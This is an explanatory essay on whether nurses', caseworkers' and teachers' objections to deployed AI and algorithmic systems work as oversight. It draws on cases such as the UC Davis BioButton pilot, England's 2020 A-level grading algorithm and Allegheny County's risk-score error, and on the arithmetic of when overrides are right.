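# Objections by frontline professionals as a check on deployed AI

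## Frontline professionals and the AI systems they work with

Hospitals, schools and welfare agencies use AI to predict who is at risk, recommend what to do, draw up staff rotas and write records. Staff often push back. A nurse dismisses an alert, a teacher regrades an essay that software has marked, a social worker declines to act on a risk score, or a union calls a strike. Some of these objections point to real faults, while others come from habit, a misreading of the software or a wish to protect the job. The difference matters to lawmakers. The Markup (2026) reported in July that one California bill would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation when they override automated care recommendations. The question is whether such objections work as oversight by finding and fixing faults in AI systems already in use.

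A frontline professional, or practitioner, is someone with trained judgment who deals directly with the patients, pupils or clients whom an AI system affects. This excludes the engineer who built the system, the manager who bought it, and some people with clinical training. For example, Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, distinguishes a nurse informaticist, who can explain how an alert travels through the electronic record, from a triage nurse, who can explain what happens when it arrives halfway through assessing a patient.

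Nurses' exposure to AI is growing quickly. In October, *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reported that 32 per cent of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work. However, looking something up with a chatbot differs from working under a score or an alert that the employer has installed.

### The systems they meet

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, follows a fictional nurse through a twelve-hour night shift that combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI during the shift. The AI systems used in nursing, teaching and social work fall into a handful of types.

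**Risk scores** estimate the chance of some event from a person's records. Hospitals use them to predict complications, and UCLA Health is preparing others to predict falls, suicide and workplace violence. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes how public agencies use them to judge whether a child will be maltreated or an offender will reoffend. Wells and Park count only models that learn patterns from data as AI, so they exclude long-standing checklists such as the Braden scale, which award points by fixed rules that experts wrote.

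**Alerts** are messages that interrupt professionals as they work. They are usually based on a score or a rule, and appear when a value crosses a threshold. Sepsis alerts, which warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, are the best-known kind. Most of the measured evidence on pushback comes from scores and rule-based alerts that predate 2025, so applying it to newer systems requires care.

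**Staffing and scheduling tools** determine how many people work a shift, and which ones. The hospital chain HCA Healthcare describes its tool, Timpani, as an easy way for nurses to enter preferences and time-off requests. The composite nurse in Wells and Park's report spends a week looking for someone who can override such a system and finds no one. Some employers also use AI to monitor staff. The Markup reported that AI had rated the empathy and tone of voice of call-centre nurses at the health system Kaiser Permanente. Kaiser said that it deploys AI with human oversight and with patient safety in mind.

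Automated notes come from software that listens to a conversation and drafts the record. Brad Goettl, the nursing chief Hagland interviewed, pointed out that on a children's ward the software has to distinguish the patient from the family.

**Tutoring and assessment software** sets exercises, answers pupils' questions or marks their work. Saxena and colleagues note that school systems also use algorithms to assign pupils to school zones and determine student performance. The idea is older than AI. In the 1970s schools brought in programmed learning materials to free teachers for pupils who needed more help, but were disappointed to find that the materials had cut out the teacher's feedback.

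**Agents** carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, and an agent at Mount Sinai in New York that calls patients before a heart procedure. When an AI system produces a score, a person normally decides whether to act on it. An agent may already have called the patient or renewed the prescription before any practitioner sees what it did, which is too late for the practitioner to stop it.

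### Oversight in three steps

Suppose software on a hospital ward reads every patient's record once an hour and estimates the chance of sudden deterioration. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software puts a red banner on the nurse's screen, and hospital protocol requires a full set of observations and a call to a doctor. One afternoon the banner appears for a man with a pulse of 118, but the nurse knows he has just climbed two flights of stairs with the physiotherapist.

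Oversight of a deployed system consists of noticing a fault, reporting it to someone who can act, and getting it corrected. A nurse who realizes that a patient's exercise has set off a false alert banner has completed only the first step. If she dismisses the banner and continues her round, the patient is probably no worse off, but nobody responsible for the software learns that exercise triggers it, and the banner will appear again on other wards.

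Oversight is formal when the employer has assigned each of those steps to somebody and keeps a record of what they did. Otherwise it is informal, and whether an objection has any effect depends on who happens to hear it. Wells and Park found that employers often give nurses untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. In a nurses' union survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40 per cent of nurses at facilities with automated predictions of patient outcomes and risks said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own clinical judgment. The union is not a neutral pollster, because it is in dispute with employers over AI, and the figure is more than two years old. Still, a nurse who cannot modify a score can notice an error and have no way to register it.

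Informal correction also hides the fault that made it necessary. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha observed a child welfare agency for two years and found caseworkers doing "repair work", extra labour squeezed into their existing hours to restore procedures and decisions that the agency's algorithms had disrupted. If caseworkers repair a failure well enough, the system appears to managers to work. Public registers of AI systems do not show these repairs either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register, lists informal workarounds and the daily practice of frontline workers among the things that analysing the register cannot reveal.

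### Street-level discretion

The standard account of why frontline staff depart from instructions predates the AI systems they now work with. The political scientist Michael Lipsky sketched it in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it in a book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion, or room to use their own judgment, over what those citizens get. Lipsky's main claim is that these many small judgments add up, so that frontline staff shape the policy people experience as much as legislators do. He wrote about public services, but much of the argument also applies to a nurse in a private hospital.

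Managers have long tried to remove discretion from frontline jobs. Lipsky thought they could not get very far, because the situations are often too complicated to reduce to a programme and the work requires responding to the human side of a case. Society wants its agencies to be impartial, but also to show compassion for special circumstances. He added that discretion also persists because it bolsters workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

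Saxena and Guha draw on a theory by Alkhatib and Bernstein, who compared street-level bureaucrats with what they called street-level algorithms. A caseworker who meets a novel case can stop and think about what the rule was for, but an algorithm applies the pattern it already has and can improve only after someone supplies new data.

Some facts never enter the data. Models in hospitals mostly analyse the electronic record, and Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the record omits important things, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. The stairs in the invented example are another such fact. In *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025), five of seven staff interviewed believed that data can overlook important nuances in a client's circumstances. Beliefs reported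 by so few people are weak evidence that staff make better decisions by considering what the data omit, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to observe.

AI systems can also catch problems that practitioners miss. Goettl, who worries about tools that developers build without nurses, is enthusiastic about sepsis models. A heart rate that goes from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours may alarm nobody until the last reading. A model can detect the trend earlier, combine it with a nurse's free-text note about nausea, and find a record of an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. The model can use the whole file while the practitioner observes the patient directly, so each has information the other lacks.

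Lipsky thought that workers sometimes use their discretion badly. They have their own interests in getting through the workload, staying safe and keeping their autonomy, and they tend to regard attempts to limit that autonomy as illegitimate. His examples include both helpful and harmful uses of discretion. Doctors in veterans' hospitals, where rules barred outpatient care, treated outpatients by listing them as awaiting admission. After Boston's housing authority adopted a plan for racial integration, its staff used emergency exceptions and mislaid files to keep favouring elderly white tenants. Anyone who treats frontline resistance as a safeguard has to account for cases like the one in Boston.

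Later writers have disputed parts of this picture. Evans and Harris, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, joined a debate over whether managers had curtailed social workers' discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* objects that Lipsky left out the discretion of senior managers, who can create the confusion and shortages that frontline staff then cope with. That objection fits AI well, because somebody in management chose the product, the threshold and the protocol on the invented ward.

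### Forms of pushback

Pushback is any act by which practitioners resist a deployed system. The mildest form is the *workaround*. For example, a nurse might wait ten minutes and enter a new pulse reading to make the system's banner go away, though officially she has used the system as intended.

An *override* means setting aside one output and acting on one's own judgment. The nurse marks the alert as not clinically relevant and does not call the doctor. If the software stores her reason, someone could later count such overrides and read the reasons for them. A *complaint* concerns the system and not only this patient. She tells the ward manager that the banner keeps appearing after physiotherapy. A concern becomes an *escalation* when it reaches someone with the authority to investigate or change the system, such as the committee that sets the threshold, but many complaints never get that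 far.

*Refusal* means declining to use a system or to carry out what it recommends. The nurse refuses if she stops responding to the banners altogether, or if the nurse in charge orders her to follow the protocol for this patient and she will not. For a single alert, whether she is overriding or refusing depends largely on whether anyone has told her to comply. In *collective action*, the ward's nurses object together, through a petition, a picket, a contract demand or a strike. The *veto*, the strongest form, is the power to prevent a system's introduction or stop its use, temporarily or permanently. A nursing council would hold a veto if it could switch the banner off until the vendor had dealt with the exercise problem.

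This order ranks the forms by how much they interfere with the system, not by how much good they do. One well-aimed email to the committee can change the threshold when a strike does not. The objector can also be wrong, whatever form the objection takes. The man on the stairs, for example, may also have an early infection, so deciding whether an objection caught a real failure requires separate tests.

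### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Practitioners can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias, a form of excessive trust, is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful information seeking. This bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a nurse accepts an incorrect warning banner and starts treatment that the patient does not need. In an omission error, no banner appears for a patient who is grey and confused, and the nurse assumes that the patient is fine.

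*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to give a needed warning, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people working without software. This is a serious problem for pushback as a form of oversight, because a missing alert gives the user nothing to notice or override.

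A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, found that erroneous decision support made an incorrect clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. Evidence on whether time pressure worsens this effect is mixed. These findings come from older tools, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias varies with the task, interface and accountability. Language models may add to it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes clinicians less likely to work out an alternative.

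Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm even when it outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. The term does not cover rejecting an algorithm that performs badly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency. In its experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake, and they often chose the human even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The nurse on the ward shows algorithm aversion if, after seeing the banner misfire following physiotherapy, they ignore it the next week when the patient really is deteriorating.

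*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places the two errors at opposite ends of one spectrum and describes automation bias as often the more dangerous. This is slightly too simple, since the same nurse can dismiss the alerts that appear and trust the system when it shows none. But the spectrum does explain why override counts are hard to interpret. A high override rate could come from attentive nurses correcting a bad model or from nurses averse to AI ignoring a good one.

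*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared the US Military Academy with the general public, suggests that rejecting correct advice (algorithm aversion) may be a more common error than following incorrect advice (automation bias), at least in some settings. The rates of algorithm aversion were 45.1 per cent in the Academy group and 44.4 per cent among the public, while the rates of automation bias were 9.0 and 3.9 per cent. Neither group consisted of nurses, teachers or social workers. The experiment also captured only commission errors, so the figures leave out anything people miss because a system didn't flag it.

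## What counts as catching a failure

Practitioners can reject good advice as well as follow bad advice, so an objection alone does not show that a system has failed. Nor does an employer's decision to withdraw the system, which may have more to do with money or bad publicity. Four tests help to separate a catch from a coincidence:

1. Evidence independent of the objection shows that the fault was real.
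2. Practitioners noticed it before other checks did, or independently of them.
3. Their objection contributed to a correction.
4. The correction left people better off.

On the invented ward, a nurse dismissed a warning banner because the patient had just climbed the stairs. Independent evidence that she was right might be a normal pulse ten minutes later, or a log showing that the banner follows most physiotherapy sessions. A colleague who also dislikes the banner would not be enough. The vendor's engineers may already have found the problem and scheduled a fix before she objected, in which case she was right but added nothing. Crediting her with the correction also requires knowing whether the hospital changed the threshold because of her email or through a routine software update. A correction can also do more damage than the fault, for example if the hospital switches off every deterioration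 alert and the next patient worsens unobserved.

An objection counts as a catch if the fault was real and the objection helped correct it. Its value depends on whether other safeguards would have found the fault anyway, and on who benefited.

Objections can be right or wrong, and employers can heed or ignore them, which gives four outcomes:

| | Heeded | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| **Objection right** | A catch: the employer corrects the fault | An ignored warning: the fault continues |
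| **Objection wrong** | A costly false alarm: people lose a useful system or output | A harmless false alarm: the system carries on working |

Cases are often hard to assign to a row, and acting on the objection makes this harder, because once a hospital switches a system off, nobody can observe what it would have caught or missed. If a system stays in use despite its users' objections, its results continue to provide evidence about who was right.

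### The BioButton pilot

In November 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, launched a monitoring programme for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients. Each patient wore a BioButton, a small chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The device's maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), called the programme transformational.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a California Nurses Association representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. The nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers. Once the device was running, its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and she often found nothing when she followed them up.

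Any clinician could check one of Beebe's objections against the list of what the BioButton records, without data from the ward. Managers had told the nurses that the device could help detect haemorrhagic strokes (bleeds in the brain) early. Beebe replied that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty rousing the patient. The BioButton measures none of these, and the vital signs it does measure change late in a stroke.

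UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. It said it had piloted the device alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. This only partly supports the nurses, who had complained that the alerts were vague. Precision alone might not make an alert useful if it arrived at the same time as the existing monitor's, and even a vague alert could be useful if it arrived hours earlier.

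The nurses plainly raised their doubts early, but it is much less clear that the doubts changed anything. A pilot tests whether a product beats what the ward already has, and this one would probably have reached the same answer if every nurse had kept quiet. Beebe attributes the result to the hospital's finding that, among the sickest patients, nurses noticed trouble much faster than the device. If so, the nurses influenced the result mainly by doing their ordinary work well, which set a standard that the BioButton failed to meet. Their objections would have added something if they had led managers to, for example, count unexplained alerts or end the pilot sooner, but neither Beebe nor the hospital describes anything like that.

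There is some evidence that the hospital was not listening. Blum, in *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care*, reports that a UC Davis spokesperson likened one nurse's concerns about false alarms from a patient monitor to "fear-mongering". Blum names neither the nurse nor the monitor, though the remark dates from around the time of the pilot.

Dropping the device probably did patients little harm, since they kept the existing monitors, and it spared nurses some pointless trips to the bedside. But the BioButton may still be useful elsewhere. KFF Health News reported that at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas, the readings go to nurses in a round-the-clock control room. Those nurses may be better able to sift the readings than a floor nurse who is also looking after other patients. The UC Davis nurses were at least partly right about the product on their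 own ward, though the hospital's pilot would probably have shown that without their objections.

### A refused order in Nevada

Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when the computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis. She was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Hospital protocol called for intravenous fluids immediately, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument changed the treatment.

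Accounts differ on what the doctor ordered. Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid, instead of the fluids. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), based on Associated Press reporting, states that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead of a large, fast one. The doctor may have ordered both. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case.

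Hart noticed the problem first, and his refusal started the argument that the doctor overheard, so Hart evidently contributed to the change. The independent evidence that he was right is the doctor's agreement, which carries some weight because the doctor had the authority to order the fluids and chose not to. But neither account includes test results or the woman's outcome.

It is also unclear what failed. The woman may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct. The error would then lie in the protocol, which called for a standard dose when this patient needed a different one, or in the charge nurse's decision to treat the protocol as binding. If Hart's hospital had retuned the sepsis model, it might have left the real problem in place. Neither account mentions any change to the model or the protocol, so as far as anyone can tell, only this patient's treatment was corrected.

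Hart believed that the refusal averted a life-threatening complication, and his reasoning is sound, but nobody can know what the fluids would have done to the patient. Judging whether the refusal left her better off would take at least one comparison case, and preferably many, of dialysis patients with the same alert, some of whom got the standard dose and some of whom did not. Hart's single account shows that an alert can become an order within minutes, and that a nurse at the bedside may know the fact that ought to stop it. It doesn't show how often nurses who refuse such orders are right. Estimating that would require a count of overrides that includes the mistaken ones.

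### England's A-level grades

The evidence is far better for the grading algorithm that England used in 2020, because it affected a whole year group at once and Parliament held hearings on what went wrong. The algorithm was a fairly simple statistical model, but *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the United Kingdom's Office for Statistics Regulation, states that its findings apply equally to machine learning and AI.

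In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic, including the A levels that most English 18-year-olds depend on for a university place. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, known as the centre assessment grade, and to rank their pupils. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, describes the model Ofqual then used to calculate grades. For each subject at each school, the model predicted the spread of grades from the school's past results, adjusted for how the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking determined which pupil got which grade. If the model predicted ten A* grades in biology at a college, the top ten pupils got them, even if the teachers had proposed twenty. Where a school had fewer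 than 15 pupils in a subject, counting earlier years, the teachers' grades carried more weight.

This design had two weaknesses. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a grade because nobody there had achieved it before. And since teachers' grades were usually generous, small classes did better than large ones, which favoured private schools over big state colleges. Taylor acknowledged in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that Ofqual knew about both. Ofqual estimated that the first affected about 0.2 per cent of young people's grades, and it was relying on appeals to correct those grades.

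Pupils got their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 280,000 of them (HuffPost UK, *A-Level Grades Fall 'Below Three Year Average', New Data Indicates*), and young people soon protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the government announced that pupils would get either the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

Pupils, whom the system graded, did much of the protesting, so this was not simply a victory for practitioners. Taylor wrote that all the teaching unions had supported the approach during consultation. Among education staff, the most specific objections came from college principals and their associations, who are managers and lobbyists more than classroom teachers. Colleges received the grades two days before pupils did. On the eve of results day, FE Week reported a survey of 81 sixth form college principals, more than a third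 of whom said that the calculated grades bore little or no resemblance to their colleges' past performance. Tes' *A-level results* (2020) reported that the Association of Colleges called for an urgent technical review on results day.

The Sixth Form Colleges Association then analysed 65,050 entries in 41 subjects, which no single teacher could have done. It found that almost one in five pupils had a lower grade than similarly qualified pupils at the same colleges in earlier years. The colleges did not beat their three-year average in any subject. The association had an interest in the answer, but it based its comparison on past results rather than opinion, and the findings fit the weakness that Ofqual had already admitted. Not every complaint from schools was as solid. FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school data, looked into why some schools had expected better results after seeing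 their pupils' average score rise at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. It traced this to how earlier attainment is measured.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects it placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result. Cambridge Assessment's *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades* points out that teachers had not ranked pupils in 2019, so Ofqual assumed that their ranking would have matched the actual order of results. This made the test easier than real use, because it excluded any mistakes teachers might make in ranking.

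The fault was real, but practitioners were not the first to notice it. According to Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, atypical pupils were a concern throughout the model's development. MPs on the Education Committee (2020) later accused Ofqual of ignoring repeated warnings, including the committee's own in July. The colleges independently discovered only how badly the model had affected them.

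It is hard to tell how much the colleges' complaints influenced the reversal. In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 2 September, Taylor described a weekend of confusion. Ministers wanted pupils to be able to appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual's board feared that up to 90 per cent of candidates would end up with their teachers' grades anyway, slowly and unevenly, and on Sunday 16 August it decided to give those grades to everyone. Tes' *A levels* (2020) reported the colleges' big analysis on the Monday morning, probably too late to affect the decision, though the principals' survey had come out before the weekend. Taylor thought the decisive problem was that pupils would not accept a lower grade based on a prediction. Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, put more emphasis on faults in the results. In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 16 September,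 he spoke of "too many inconsistencies in the grades" and of more cases than any appeals system could handle. The colleges' complaints relate more directly to Williamson's explanation than to Taylor's.

Taylor gave MPs an example that helps to explain why it is difficult to tell whether the teachers' grades were more accurate than the algorithm's. Take 1,000 pupils who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. Teachers who give every pupil the likeliest grade will award 1,000 As, whereas exams would have produced about 800, so the teachers' grades are too high for about 200 pupils. The algorithm awards the right total, 800 As, by marking down 200 pupils. If the ranking within the group is no better than chance, 160 of those 200 would have got an A, and 160 of the pupils who keep one would have missed it, making 320 errors. The algorithm is more accurate than the teachers on individual grades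 only if more than half of the pupils it marks down would have missed an A.

Nobody can say whether the real rankings were that good. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) explain in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that no pupil both sat the exams and received a teacher's grade, so there is no true result to check against. They found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade above those of earlier years, with little sign of new bias between groups of pupils. The teachers' grades were clearly worse than the algorithm's as a picture of the country. On their own, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year.

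Later work found that the gains were uneven. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* describes a study of 941,708 university applicants that compared final grades with teachers' pre-pandemic predictions and found average inflation of about a third of a grade. In psychology, inflation was 0.414 of a grade for private school applicants and 0.253 for state school applicants, although state schools with many disadvantaged pupils also gained more than most. Anders, Macmillan and colleagues found survey evidence that pupils with graduate parents had benefited unfairly. Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond teacher assessed grades* that the inflated grades of 2020 and 2021 slightly widened the gap between private and state schools and narrowed the gap between boys and girls.

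The reversal left no pupil with a lower grade than the algorithm had given, and it greatly helped pupils whose grades had been badly wrong. But it harmed others, such as the following year's applicants, who had to compete with holders of inflated grades. One MP on the committee said he was getting more complaints about the consequences of the reversal than about the original results. The sixth form colleges had asked only that Ofqual recalibrate the model and run it again, with teachers' grades as the fallback. Taylor doubted that a better algorithm would have satisfied anyone, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models. He may be right about public opinion, but a rerun might still have repaired the damage to large colleges with less grade inflation.

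### Which cases become known

All three cases attracted publicity. Beebe is a union representative, Hart told his story to reporters covering nurses' opposition to AI, and the A-level results provoked demonstrations and parliamentary hearings. Other well-documented disputes reach the public through the courts. Unions, lawyers and journalists all have reason to prefer cases in which the professional was right and the machine was dangerous, and good stories get repeated. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, lists Hart's refusal as a separate incident on its *Nurses* page, but the entry's only source is the Scientific American article. Someone compiling examples could find Hart's story in three places, all relying on his account alone.

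Public accounts of frontline objections rarely include problems that were fixed quickly. If a nurse emails the right committee and it adjusts a threshold the same week, people rarely contact a reporter about it. Leaving out these cases makes objections look less useful than they are. Cases where a nurse refused a correct recommendation and the patient suffered are also rarely reported, because the nurse has strong reasons to keep quiet and the hospital may prefer to as well. As a result, objections look more reliable than they are.

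Selective publicity can make practitioners' refusals look far more accurate than they are. For example, practitioners might be right in 50 of 100 refusals. If 25 of the correct refusals become public but only one of the mistaken ones does, readers will see a success rate of 96 per cent (25 of 26) instead of 50. Employers and vendors also filter the record, since they publicize launches more readily than abandoned pilots.

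To estimate how often practitioners are right, researchers need cases they chose without knowing the outcomes, such as every override on a ward in a given month or every complaint a committee received in a year. Collecting more stories selected with the outcome already known would not help.

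## Overriding a single recommendation: when practitioners are right

Researchers have studied large sets of overrides in child welfare, prescribing, bail courts and hiring. Some of the results reflect well on the professionals and others very badly. Much of the difference depends on how accurate the system was, how rare the danger was and what the professional knew that the system did not.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

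Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is deteriorating. Suppose a nurse answers correctly with probability *h* and the software with probability *a*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The nurse alone is right with probability h(1 − a), and the software alone with probability a(1 − h). The nurse's chance of being right in a disagreement is therefore:

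h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

If the nurse is right 80 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, the nurse is right in only 31 per cent of their disagreements. If the software's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, perhaps because the ward has started taking a different kind of patient, the figure rises to 73 per cent.

| Software's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Nurse right | Nurse's share |
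|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 320 | 73% |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| 90% | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | 4% |

The nurse is equally skilled in every row. A professional can be good at the job and still be wrong in most overrides, because the software is better on average.

These figures assume that the nurse overrides the software whenever they disagree, but she can do better by overriding it only when she knows a decisive fact that is missing from the record, such as the flight of stairs in the earlier example. Suppose this happens in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and that in those cases she is right 95 per cent of the time and the software only half the time. Always following the software, which is right 90 per cent of the time overall, gives 900 correct answers, and always following the nurse gives 800. Following the nurse in those 50 cases and the software in the rest gives about 922.

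In practice, the nurse's and the software's errors are rarely independent, because both often rely on the same chart. If the chart lists the wrong weight, both may be wrong. Suppose shared mistakes raise the number of cases in which both are wrong from 20 in 1,000 to 70, while each stays as accurate overall as before. Disagreements then fall from 260 to 160, and the nurse is right in 30 of them, or 19 per cent, a smaller share than before. Overrides also cannot catch the 50 additional shared mistakes, because the nurse agrees with the software in those cases.

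The decision to override also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a deterioration does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary call to a doctor, the nurse should call whenever the chance of deterioration exceeds one in eleven. A nurse can therefore be sensible to raise an alarm that the software did not, even if she is usually wrong when she does so. To dismiss the software's alarm, she needs to be more than 90 per cent confident that the patient is not deteriorating.

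### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave false risk scores to people who were deciding whether children were in danger, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose.

Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning system that draws on records of welfare, criminal justice and health services. It scores from 1 to 20 how likely the agency is to remove the child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again, and the worker sees the higher score. If the removal score reached 18, the tool flagged the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

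Until December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed some workers the wrong score. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. It excluded reports that the county must investigate by law and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

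Workers responded well when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. This seems to have been sensible, because the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15 per cent of the other families investigated.

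The evidence on overstated risk is thinner. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake, which may reflect a modest ability to spot false alarms. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a follow-up paper, but had only 41 mistakenly flagged reports, too few to settle the question. After controlling for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, they found some signs that false flags may instead have pushed workers into investigating families needlessly.

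These results also do not show that workers recognised any particular score as wrong. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error in a family's score from the family's characteristics, and the families with understated scores really were at higher risk. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone, or saw a long history in the records, might therefore have investigated without giving the score much thought. Even so, investigating such cases is roughly what a human check on a faulty system is supposed to do.

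The call workers did better than people in the prescribing experiment described earlier, who missed more errors when the software failed to warn them. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the call workers still had the original records, which showed the family's correct history, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who join after a tool arrives may not do as well. The overrides protected individual children but did not fix the tool, which kept showing wrong scores for well over a year.

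The county's data also show a smaller racial gap in the workers' decisions than the algorithm alone would have produced. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, considered a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every child with a corrected score of 15 or more. It would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers' actual decisions had a gap of 9 points. After the county supplied a corrected dataset, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything in an *Extended Analysis* and found slightly smaller gaps, 17.9 points for the algorithm alone and 7.1 for the workers.

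The correction reversed a different result. In the original analysis, the algorithm alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it, but in the corrected one it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

The racial finding is easy to overstate. In the corrected data, the workers' gap before the tool arrived was 7.8 points, so they mostly carried on as before. Nobody proposed letting the algorithm decide alone. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, since fairness depends on which children needed an investigation. Algorithms can also narrow gaps. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

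Cheng and colleagues interviewed and observed 13 call workers and supervisors, and their findings are more useful for understanding why people overrode the scores. Workers complained that the tool ignored the allegation and overrated families with long histories of using public services. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. The tool may have been right about the long-term risk, but it predicted events over the next two years, while workers were also judging whether the child was safe now. The formula assumes that the tool's score and the worker's judgment are about the same outcome, which was often not the case here.

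### Medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, risky drug combinations and excessive doses, mostly by applying fixed rules. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to 2019. Depending on the study, doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of the alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

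The share of overrides judged appropriate varied greatly with the type of alert. For allergy alerts, it was above 80 per cent in most studies. For alerts about patients' kidneys, it ranged from 12 to 87.5 per cent, and for drug interactions, from zero in one study to 84 per cent in another. An average across such varied results would mean very little.

The reviewers were usually clinical pharmacists or doctors, and one study also used a nurse. They drew up criteria from guidelines and earlier research, read the patients' charts, and decided whether the prescriber's stated reason was acceptable. Reviewers who looked at the same override mostly agreed, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). However, reviewers who agree can still share a bad criterion. One of the most common accepted reasons was that the doctor would monitor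 the patient, and Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed that the monitoring took place.

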